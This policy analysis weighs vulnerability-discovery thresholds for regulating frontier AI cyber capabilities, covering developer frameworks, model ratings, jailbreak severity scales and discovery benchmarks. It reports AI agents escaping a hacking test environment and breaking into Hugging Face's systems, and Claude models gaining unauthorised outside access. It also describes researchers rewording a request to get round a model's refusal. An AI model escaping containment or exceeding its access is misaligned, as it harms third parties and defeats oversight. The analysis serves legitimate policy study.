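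Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find flaws and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Finding flaws is not enough to meet either criterion. In the 2025 text, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to the commentary on the framework, the High level is vague, the Critical level is extremely high, and neither matches current risk well, because AI might greatly increase what human hackers can do well before it automates their work.

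Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that could cause it. Its "Cyber 2" outcome is the "automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities" in popular software with good security, before defenders can find and patch them. The scenario behind it, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, requires a model to find and exploit flaws that "would take human expert teams one month or more, on average, to find", and to do so quickly or for far less than the same service costs on the black market.

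Meta measures how hard a flaw is by how long it takes to find, and also requires exploitation. Its one-month threshold is the most concrete test of difficulty in the three frameworks, and it excludes the kind of simple flaw in Amazon's report on Fable 5, but it would be awkward to apply. The OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years, but nobody knows how many people had looked at that code or how hard they had tried, so we can't tell how long a team would have needed to find it. Testers would have to ask experts for an estimate or pay a team to search.

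A model reaches the first cyber level in Google DeepMind's framework if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", where uplift means the extra ability a user gets from the model. The framework mentions neither discovery nor exploitation, so a model that only found flaws would count if that help led to enough extra harm, while one that could also exploit them might not if it led to little. This is nearly a risk threshold, so applying it requires estimating risk, which is difficult. Jackson and colleagues complain that "sufficient uplift" has no stated baseline, and that words like "meaningful" and "significant" in other companies' thresholds are also open to interpretation.

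Most other developers also pair discovery with exploitation. Amazon's threshold covers a model that would help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools already allow. Microsoft's Critical level includes a model that helps a low-skilled person identify and exploit major vulnerabilities. The exception is Magic, a start-up that develops AI programmers. One of its tests, which does not cover exploits, is whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new zero-days. A regulator could cite this test as a precedent for a threshold based on discovery alone, but applying it would require knowing what the expert's search would have cost without the model.

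The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has tried to work out what these texts have in common. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) compares the thresholds of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds agreement on two dangers. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a model that carries out an attack from start to finish with no human involved.

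According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every company treats the "discovery of zero-day exploits" as a major marker, because moving from known weaknesses to unknown ones is a notable jump in ability. The phrase carelessly combines discovering vulnerabilities with building exploits, so it is unclear which one the companies agreed on. Their own texts suggest that they mostly meant both.

The Forum is also more cautious about evidence than a fixed discovery threshold would be. It recommends that developers test for five abilities, and compare the results with what people can already do using other resources:

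- planning an attack, for instance by gathering information on a target;
- discovering a new zero-day exploit;
- developing complex malware;
- gaining greater privileges within a system the attacker has already entered;
- carrying out an autonomous attack on a well-defended target.

It adds that developers should consider these together, that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. The companies agree that finding zero-days is a warning sign, but they have not agreed that it is enough to justify restricting a model. They also have an interest in making that judgement themselves.

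### How developers have applied them

In early 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI rated one of its models High for cybersecurity for the first time. Its models had been improving quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

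On 5 February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a High cybersecurity rating. The decision rested more on the trend and caution about where it led than on any one zero-day. The restrictions were correspondingly light. OpenAI released the model with the safeguards that a High rating requires and began a trusted-access pilot for security work, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

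Anthropic was stricter two months later with Mythos Preview. It had direct evidence that the model could, when asked, find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues compare such models to fuzzers, which helped attackers at first and later became a standard tool of defence. They expect defenders to eventually benefit most from AI models too, but they worry about the period before that. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Releasing it to everyone would have let attackers search for the rest before they were patched.

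GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer applying a written threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of tests and expert assessments it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network access and added protection for its weights. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at that level.

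The evidence included both finding flaws and exploiting them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found two zero-days outside the test set and used them in an exploit chain. In separate expert-led trials, it built one chain that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

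This is good evidence that Astra met OpenAI's definition. It also shows that a test of known flaws can mislead in either direction, because the perfect score might have reflected memorization and the two zero-days were a surprise. OpenAI designed the benchmark's replacement, chose what to publish and decided whether Astra had passed, so outsiders had to trust OpenAI on much of this.

The restrictions are harder to attribute to the rating. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and delayed a larger training run until 28 August. It did both partly because of a separate incident, in which other OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then decided that its safeguards were sufficient. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra widely on 3 September, less than four weeks after first saying that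 the model might be Critical. Only the model's most advanced cyber abilities stayed limited, initially to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers were meant to catch some of the rest.

In practice, a rule that once provided for halting development thus led to delays, better safeguards and a broad release. That is consistent with its text, which allowed work to resume once OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had also written the rule, and by 18 August it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company can change its own voluntary threshold, which is a good reason for supporters of thresholds to want one in law.

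OpenAI used the Critical rating again on 5 November for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built specifically to find and exploit flaws. The previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claims that the model found 81 serious zero-days in the Firefox browser and helped write working exploits for hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel. This time only a small group of vetted customers got access. OpenAI checks their identity and requires them to accept limits on use and connect only from approved addresses, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026).

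Astra and GPT-6 Cyber therefore have the same rating but very different restrictions. A test reported by Infobae helps explain the difference. On a set of known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, Astra with filters refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. OpenAI was restricting access according to what users could get a model to do, which depends on its safeguards as well as its underlying ability.

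In December, the British government's AI Security Institute said that two OpenAI models had completed its simulation of an attack on the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The result carried no restriction. The test also measured a much later stage than finding flaws, since a model has to get through a network to complete it.

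### Is discovery really the scarce step?

The argument for a discovery threshold depends heavily on the claim that attackers are limited by how many flaws they can find. Suppose a criminal group can find two useful zero-days a year and has the staff to exploit ten. A model that finds two hundred would let the group carry out ten attacks, five times as many as before. If the group had the staff to exploit only two, the extra flaws would be of no use to it.

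There is plenty of evidence that other steps hold attackers back more than finding flaws does. Attackers leave the overwhelming majority of publicly known flaws unused, which suggests that they are not short of them. They can also do serious damage without new ones. Jackson and colleagues recount how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords, wrote malware and stole data, and ransom demands reached $500,000. Nothing in that account required a zero-day. The researchers argue that thresholds focused on novel and spectacular attacks can miss this more ordinary harm. The Frontier Model Forum likewise accepts that the critical bottleneck may come at any stage of an attack.

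Anthropic's results also show these models finding flaws more easily than exploiting them, at least on the targets tested. The company sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, a model it sold to the general public, and all of them were real. Yet the model almost never managed to write a working exploit on its own. Even Mythos Preview failed to write a working exploit for a flaw it had found in the software that separates customers' machines in a data centre.

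Supporters of the threshold can answer that attackers may be short of usable flaws even though the catalogue contains hundreds of thousands of unused ones. Most of those have fixes, and many are in obscure programs or would give an attacker very little. A hospital that installs its updates is protected against old flaws in its software but not against a new one, so an attacker who wants to get into that hospital may have few flaws to use.

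How much help with discovery matters also depends on the attacker. Novices lack nearly every skill an attack requires, so help with discovery alone does little for them. Intelligence agencies and the best criminal groups already know how to write exploits and move through a network, so new flaws might be what they lack. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' thresholds generally neglect these highly skilled groups, although they could do the most harm. Magic's threshold, which does not require an exploit, is also written with a malicious expert in mind. Discovery seems a sensible thing to worry about if the concern is Chinese or Russian military intelligence, as it was in Lutnick's letter, but not if the concern is novices.

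The best argument for regulating on discovery is that it gives early warning, even if the ability to find flaws is not scarce. Carlini and colleagues attribute gains in finding, fixing and exploiting bugs to the same general improvements. In March 2026 Anthropic still described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In April it announced a model that did both. If exploitation tends to follow discovery that closely, a regulator who waits for working exploits will have almost no warning, while one who tracks discovery might have a model generation to prepare.

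That interval comes from one pair of models from one company, so it could easily be longer or shorter elsewhere. A threshold low enough to have given warning of Mythos Preview would also have covered Opus 4.6, which could barely exploit anything and was already on sale. That would have been a reasonable precaution if crossing the threshold only required the developer to run more tests and guard the model's weights. But if the developer had to withdraw the model, defenders would have lost a tool that had just found 112 real bugs in Firefox.

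## Three alternatives to a fixed discovery threshold

Some critics of a fixed threshold accept that finding flaws can be dangerous, but would restrict only models that find more than public models can. They argue that withdrawing Opus 4.6 would have done little to hinder attackers if they could get the same help from another company's model. Other critics would restrict a model only once it can build exploits or carry out attacks. Still others would regulate the people who use the models and the companies whose software has the flaws.

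### Counting only the gain over public models

Suppose three public models can each find a certain kind of flaw, and a government restricts one of them. Attackers and defenders can both switch to the other two. The restriction may therefore do less damage than its critics claim, but it still causes disruption and makes nobody safer. On this view, a regulator should restrict a model only for its capability gain, meaning how much it lets a user do beyond what other public models already allow.

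Anthropic has given Fable 5 a discovery threshold that rises as rival models improve. It wants the model's classifiers to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", by which it means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If many other models could find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix it too.

It is hard to apply to individual requests. A request to review a file looks much the same whether the file contains an obvious mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for 27 years, and the classifier has to allow or block the request before anyone knows which. This may be one reason Anthropic still blocks a large share of the requests it considers low-risk.

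In July, Anthropic applied the same idea to jailbreaks in a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as scanners, fuzzers and other AI models. The top score of 4 goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level results or greatly speed up experts' work. A jailbreak that produces many false leads scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
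- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets 0.

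Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is broad, easy to use and widely known. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a popular logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

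Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic therefore accepts part of the argument for a discovery threshold, since one serious zero-day can justify a strong response before anyone has written an exploit for it.

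Anthropic has an interest in how people rate jailbreaks. If its tests of other models were sound, the jailbreak that led to the June controls would probably have rated CJS-0. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the company as trying to write rules for the whole industry. This interest is a good reason for somebody else to choose the baseline models and tools, though it does not make the four criteria wrong.

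Anthropic had promised to develop the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, to which all four companies belong, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, the closest thing to an agreed version of the scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's framework.

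The Forum kept the four criteria under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. Its baseline also changes over time and includes services sold on the black market. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores zero for capability gain if criminals already sell an equally good service. A jailbreak gets the top score if it leaves the model about as capable of attacks as one with no safeguards. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

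Both documents rate jailbreaks, so a regulator would have to adapt them to rate models. In February, the Frontier Model Forum suggested a way to do this, which is to filter models by training compute and then compare each remaining model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable.

The main objection to a moving baseline, raised by Jackson and colleagues, is that small improvements add up. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that finds at least 25% more serious flaws than the best public model, and developers release five models in a row, each 20% better than the last. None of them crosses the threshold, yet the fifth finds about two and a half times as many flaws as the model that was public at the start. If an open-weight model that the regulator should have stopped is released, it also raises the baseline permanently, and every later model up to that level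 passes.

Small gains can also add up across users. Anthropic's top score for capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak helps experts. A model that helped 10,000 novices a little might score low, although together they might do more damage than one expert. The Frontier Model Forum lists such cumulative gain as an open question.

An assessor might also overlook how much easier a newer model makes it to find flaws. A researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that, with a weaker prompt, it finds more than earlier models do, according to Vicens. But if an expert can get an older model to find the same flaw with elaborate instructions, the assessor might put the newer model's capability gain at zero.

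Supporters of a moving baseline can fairly reply that once the fourth model is public, restricting the fifth takes away only the last 20%. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's example of the tools available in 2021, would show how much the danger had grown. But acting on it then would mean restricting four models that people already use, and nobody could recall any that were open-weight. A fixed threshold does better only if it stops the early increases in capability, which means applying it before release and to every developer whose model attackers could use instead.

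A moving baseline might also suit a government that only wants to delay attackers. The government could restrict a model while defenders used it to find and repair flaws, then lift the restriction once public models caught up. The benefit would depend on how long the model's lead lasted and how much defenders repaired in that time. The approach also depends on comparing models fairly, and developers have not agreed how to do that. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

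### Waiting for exploits or attacks

Anthropic's researchers were more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that what "concerned us most" was that the model could turn vulnerabilities into exploit primitives and combine those into complete attack chains.

An exploit primitive is a small, reliable capability that an attacker gets from a flaw, such as overwriting memory at an address they choose. Typing 24 characters into the surname program doesn't give an attacker a primitive, because it damages whatever happens to be next to the buffer and the attacker can't choose what to overwrite.

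A strong reason to set the threshold at exploitation is that finding flaws no longer distinguishes the most dangerous models very well, while building exploits still did in the spring of 2026. Cheng and colleagues gave several models known flaws in a browser component. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the barrier that keeps such flaws contained. A threshold based on triggering the flaws would have covered every model in the test.

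Setting the trigger later, at exploitation, should also hinder defenders less, since maintainers can usually write a repair without a working exploit. It would still get in the way of some legitimate work, because penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their systems, need exploits. Anthropic accepts that exploit development is part of these testers' daily work, but blocks it in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

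The trigger could come later still, when a model can carry out a complete attack with no human help. The main argument for this is scale. Human attackers need rest and can work on only a limited number of targets, whereas the Frontier Model Forum points out that an autonomous system could attack many targets continuously. A regulator would still have to specify the target, because breaking into a neglected server is much easier than breaking into a bank. Several developers' thresholds require the target to be well defended, but the Forum finds little agreement on what counts as well defended.

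The main drawback of a later trigger is that it leaves less time to act. Anthropic's models became able to exploit vulnerabilities soon after they could find them, and Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If they were right, a government that waited for Mythos Preview had at most about a year to write a rule, apply it to other developers and get vulnerable software repaired.

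On 22 June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned that AI would soon transform both attack and defence. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (Regan, 2026) quotes them as saying that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies urged organisations to improve their defences and did not propose a threshold, but a short timeline makes it riskier to wait for proof that a model can carry out attacks.

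Testing for later-stage abilities can also be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws. They escaped the test environment and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, a US think tank. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Regulators who wait for a model to demonstrate a complete attack need to be confident that the test environment will contain it.

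Supporters of a later trigger can avoid some of these problems by using more than one threshold. Regulators could require a developer to test a model further and protect it against theft once it can find vulnerabilities, and limit who may use it once it can reliably exploit them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers already use tiers, so that precautions begin well before the risk becomes intolerable. But the early tier is a discovery threshold, so regulators would still need a sound way to measure discovery, and enough time between the two tiers for the early precautions to make a difference.

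### Regulating users, software makers and repairs

Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, does not think developers can separate discovery from repair. In her post for Luta Security, she writes that Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to "review the code for security issues". They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

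The researchers got round the refusal because a model has to find a missing length check before it can add one. Anyone can then find the flaw by comparing the original code with the repaired version, as attackers do with software updates. A developer that wants to stop users from finding flaws with its model therefore has to block some repairs as well.

Moussouris is right about open-ended requests to fix a program, but a maintainer who already has a report of a flaw can tell the model what to fix, so that repair requires no discovery. Anthropic classes the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign and does not intend its classifiers to block it. A discovery restriction could allow these repairs while still preventing the model from helping with unknown flaws. A maintainer with a long list of unrepaired bugs might find that loss tolerable.

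Many maintainers do have such a list. In a Reuters report by Vicens on 20 May, the researcher with early access to Mythos said that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months, if not years. The researcher said the hard part was confirming which findings were real, deciding which mattered most and fixing them without breaking anything. Isaac Evans, the head of the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but thought the reaction to it went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would work in practice.

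Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior cybersecurity official at the FBI, told Reuters that most threats still did not involve AI. She said attackers had become very good without it, and some ransomware attacks took less than an hour. If she is right, restricting AI models would not affect most current attacks.

Other details in the same report make discovery look more important. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said that Mythos could scan code much faster and help experienced staff reduce false positives, so AI was easing part of the validation problem too. The researcher with early access conceded that the model had made it easier for less skilled people to find flaws. Google had recently reported catching a major criminal group that had used AI to find an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. Evans and Kaiser both work for security companies, which have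 products to sell whatever the government does about models, and their accounts are better evidence of what slows defenders than of what attackers might do next.

Aspen Digital likewise argues that defence is now limited by the work of validating flaws, maintainers' time and the work of installing fixes, and that the US government has prioritised restricting models over helping critical infrastructure. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had reported to them, and several had asked it to slow down. Restrictions can also hurt defenders in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests for help, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

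Critics who think regulation should not target the model have proposed three alternatives. The first is to control who may use the most capable models. The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it and whether they have permission to test the system, so a rule could require developers to check both. Anthropic already runs a Cyber Verification Program, which it says lets it block potential attackers more aggressively without cutting off people who are securing their own software. The list of approved organisations that Lutnick attached to Mythos 5 worked similarly.

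Another remedy is a law requiring software companies to check serious reports of flaws within a set time, release fixes by a deadline and keep supplying updates while people still use the product. These duties would apply however the flaw was found. The law would also have to require users to install the fixes. A directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already requires federal agencies to decide which flaws to deal with first by considering whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether an attack can be automated and how much damage it could do.

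The third alternative is for governments to pay for fixing vulnerabilities, either by funding maintainers directly or by giving them tools and trained staff. Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of useful models and scaffolds, along with tested procedures and guidance on checking results. It warns that handing out models without this support would only produce noise, because many defenders have no experience of vulnerability research and cannot judge a model's output.

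These remedies would be useful with or without AI, but they are slow. Aspen Digital would distribute the tools through advisory councils for critical infrastructure that the government created in July, but the councils had no members when it made its proposal. Owners of old equipment may need years to replace it. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told Regan that smaller businesses which had underinvested in security would be "like sitting ducks". A duty on software makers would not protect those businesses until they installed the updates.

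The remedies also do not bind attackers, who can lie about who they are, steal an approved user's account or download an open-weight model that requires no account. Restricting one company's model does not bind someone with an open-weight model either, which weakens this objection. The two approaches differ more in speed. A government can restrict a hosted model within hours, as it did in June, while repairing the world's software will take years.

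If repair is as slow as the practitioners say, that may even be a reason to restrict models. Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs can fix 50 flaws a month, and a new model lets anyone find 500. Even if defenders find all 500 first, 450 remain unrepaired at the end of the month, and an attacker with the same model can find them too. Giving the model only to maintainers at first would let them repair the worst flaws before attackers got it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for limiting access to Mythos Preview.

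This argument fails if attackers already have a model that is nearly as good, because maintainers would then gain no head start. It also fails if the restriction keeps the model from the people who do the repairs, as the June order did for some of them. Limiting access and paying for repairs are compatible, and limiting access does little good if nobody uses the extra time to fix vulnerabilities.

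### The facts in dispute

The case for a fixed discovery threshold and the three alternatives rest on different answers to these questions:

1. Can testers measure how well a model finds unknown flaws before its release, and would other testers get similar results with different scaffolds or more computing time? A fixed threshold and a moving baseline both depend on this. A moving baseline also requires testers to give the older models a fair chance.
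2. How many of the flaws that the leading models find are both serious and new? If most are minor or already known, the number of discoveries says little about danger.
3. How much of this can public and open-weight models already do, and how quickly do they catch up with a restricted model? The smaller the gap, the less a restriction on one model achieves.
4. How soon after models learn to find serious flaws do they learn to exploit them reliably? A long delay would make it safer to wait for exploits, while a very short one would make discovery the only useful warning.
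5. Do attackers use the new flaws before defenders repair them, and is either side held back mainly by a shortage of flaws? If attackers have all the flaws they need and repair is the main constraint on defence, money for repairs may do more good than a restriction on discovery.
6. Can regulators write a rule that developers cannot easily game, that leaves defenders with the tools they need, and that they can update as fast as the models improve? If not, controls on users and duties on software makers become more attractive, though regulators would have to show that they can enforce those too.

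## How vulnerability discovery is measured

A threshold based on discovery needs a test that gives roughly the same result no matter who runs it. Testers measure discovery in four main ways. They can ask a model to reproduce known flaws, plant new flaws in real software for it to find, let it search live software and count the flaws that maintainers confirm, or measure the longest hacking task it can finish. Results can vary with the test and the settings. One of Anthropic's models scores higher than its predecessor on one discovery test but lower on another, and changing the settings nearly tripled one OpenAI model's score.

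### Recall, precision and false positives

Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities and a model submits 15 reports. The maintainers find that 12 are right and three are wrong (false positives). Recall is the share of the existing vulnerabilities that the model found, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of the model's reports that were right, here 12 out of 15, or 80%. Recall means little without precision, because a model that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall but its reports would be useless.

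Recall is hard to measure because the tester has to know how many flaws there are, and nobody knows that for software in everyday use. Testers therefore use flaws they already know about or have planted. Measuring precision takes labour because somebody has to check every report. Many testers avoid this work by accepting only flaws that a machine can confirm, usually by crashing the program.

### Reproducing known flaws

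The best-known test of this kind is CyberGym, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built from 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, and all had fixes before they went into the test. The standard version works as follows:

1. The model gets the program's source code from just before the fix, a copy of the program that it can run, and a short description of the flaw. The median description is 24 words long and gives details such as the type of flaw and roughly where it is.
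2. The model writes an input that is supposed to trigger the flaw, runs it, looks at what happened and tries again if necessary.
3. The testers run the input on the old version of the program and on the repaired one. Both versions contain sanitizers, which are extra checks that deliberately crash the program when it does something unsafe with memory, such as a buffer overflow.
4. The model succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not. The second condition is meant to show that the model triggered the flaw it was told about and not some other one.

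For the surname program, the description might mention a missing length check. The model would have to work out how names reach the buffer and send one that is too long. The score is the percentage of the 1,507 flaws that the model reproduces.

CyberGym is a clean test, but it mostly measures something other than discovery, because the model starts with a description of the vulnerability it is looking for. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from about 9% to 3.5%. The test also covers only memory errors that a fuzzer had already found in C and C++ programs, so it can't show whether a model finds what fuzzers miss. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI has been particularly useful for finding logic bugs, which traditional tools would not flag, but CyberGym doesn't include any.

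In 2025, the best model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of the flaws. By the following spring, Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 66.6%, according to *CyberGym Benchmark*, a wiki page that collects published results. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives June scores for three later models. The table also includes a result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its published report on testing that model.

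| System | CyberGym score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | *CyberGym Benchmark* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | Machine Heart |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | *CyberGym Benchmark* |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Machine Heart |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | Machine Heart |
| Microsoft MDASH (several models in one scaffold) | 88.45% | *CyberGym Benchmark* |

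The 16.5-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may overstate the improvement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), taken from a later Anthropic system card. If Mythos Preview's score stands, the revision reduces the gap to about nine points, nearly half the original difference, although neither model changed.

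The scores near the top of the table are even less informative. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which would limit scores to about 95%, and suspects that the true ceiling is lower. It considers the test "essentially saturated", meaning that the best models already score about as high as the test allows. If the 1,507 flaws are a fair sample of flaws of this kind, random variation also gives a score near 83% a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, which is as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.

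Opus 4.8 reproduced the described flaw in 78.1% of tasks but caused a crash of any kind in 95.7%. According to Epoch AI, the instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. Some of the difference between the leading models' scores may therefore come from how they interpret the instructions.

A crash from the wrong flaw can be more important than one from the intended flaw. In 2025 tests, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed the repaired versions of programs. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest versions, and the researchers traced them to nine zero-days. CyberGym scores those 35 inputs as failures, though a regulator worried about zero-days would care about them most.

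Two newer tests come closer to measuring discovery. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which a model must identify a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. The vulnerabilities still come mainly from historical records. Anthropic's internal test, which it calls OSS-Fuzz after the Google service, gives the model an up-to-date program and an entry point (a place where a fuzzer can feed in data), but no clues about what is wrong. The set has about 830 entry points from 228 projects, all with inputs already known to cause a crash, so the testers know there is something to find. The model gets the lowest passing grade for a memory-safety crash and higher grades for turning the flaw into the beginnings of an exploit.

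In the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5 earned at least the lowest grade on 80% of the entry points, Opus 4.8 on 61.5%, Sonnet 5 on 54.5% and the older Sonnet 4.6 on 31.6%. The order of the two Sonnet models is reversed on CyberGym, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.2% and Sonnet 5 scored 52.7%. Anthropic ran at least one of the models on an older scaffold in the OSS-Fuzz test, which may explain part of the reversal. A regulator with a threshold of 60% on CyberGym would have restricted Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 5, while a threshold of 50% on OSS-Fuzz would have done the opposite.

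The OSS-Fuzz test is also becoming less able to distinguish between the top models on discovery. Quartz (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, about as often as Mythos 5, but Opus 5 turned far fewer of them into working exploits.

### Planting new flaws

Newly planted flaws are useful for testing because they are absent from a model's training data and the tester knows how many there are. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest test of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025 with systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools.

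In the competition described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on older, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and put them in real open-source programs such as cURL and Wireshark. Each system got the source code and a set of entry points. In some tasks it had to search the whole program, and in others only a recent change. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

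A system scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a repair that removed the flaw without breaking the program. The penalty for wrong answers was small. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its score, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. But Theori, a security company, had more points than the second-placed team before penalties and finished third because of them.

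DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports a final count in which the teams found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. Recall, the share of planted flaws found, was 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The teams also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted. Even with planted flaws, the organisers initially announced the wrong total, 70, which would have put recall at 77%.

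The 86% figure combines the results of all seven teams, counting a flaw if any team found it. It also doesn't measure how much the language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary fuzzer on the parts of the programs that contained planted flaws, and it found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. This suggests that many of the flaws could be found without AI, although the competing systems, unlike the fuzzer, had to work out which parts of the programs to search.

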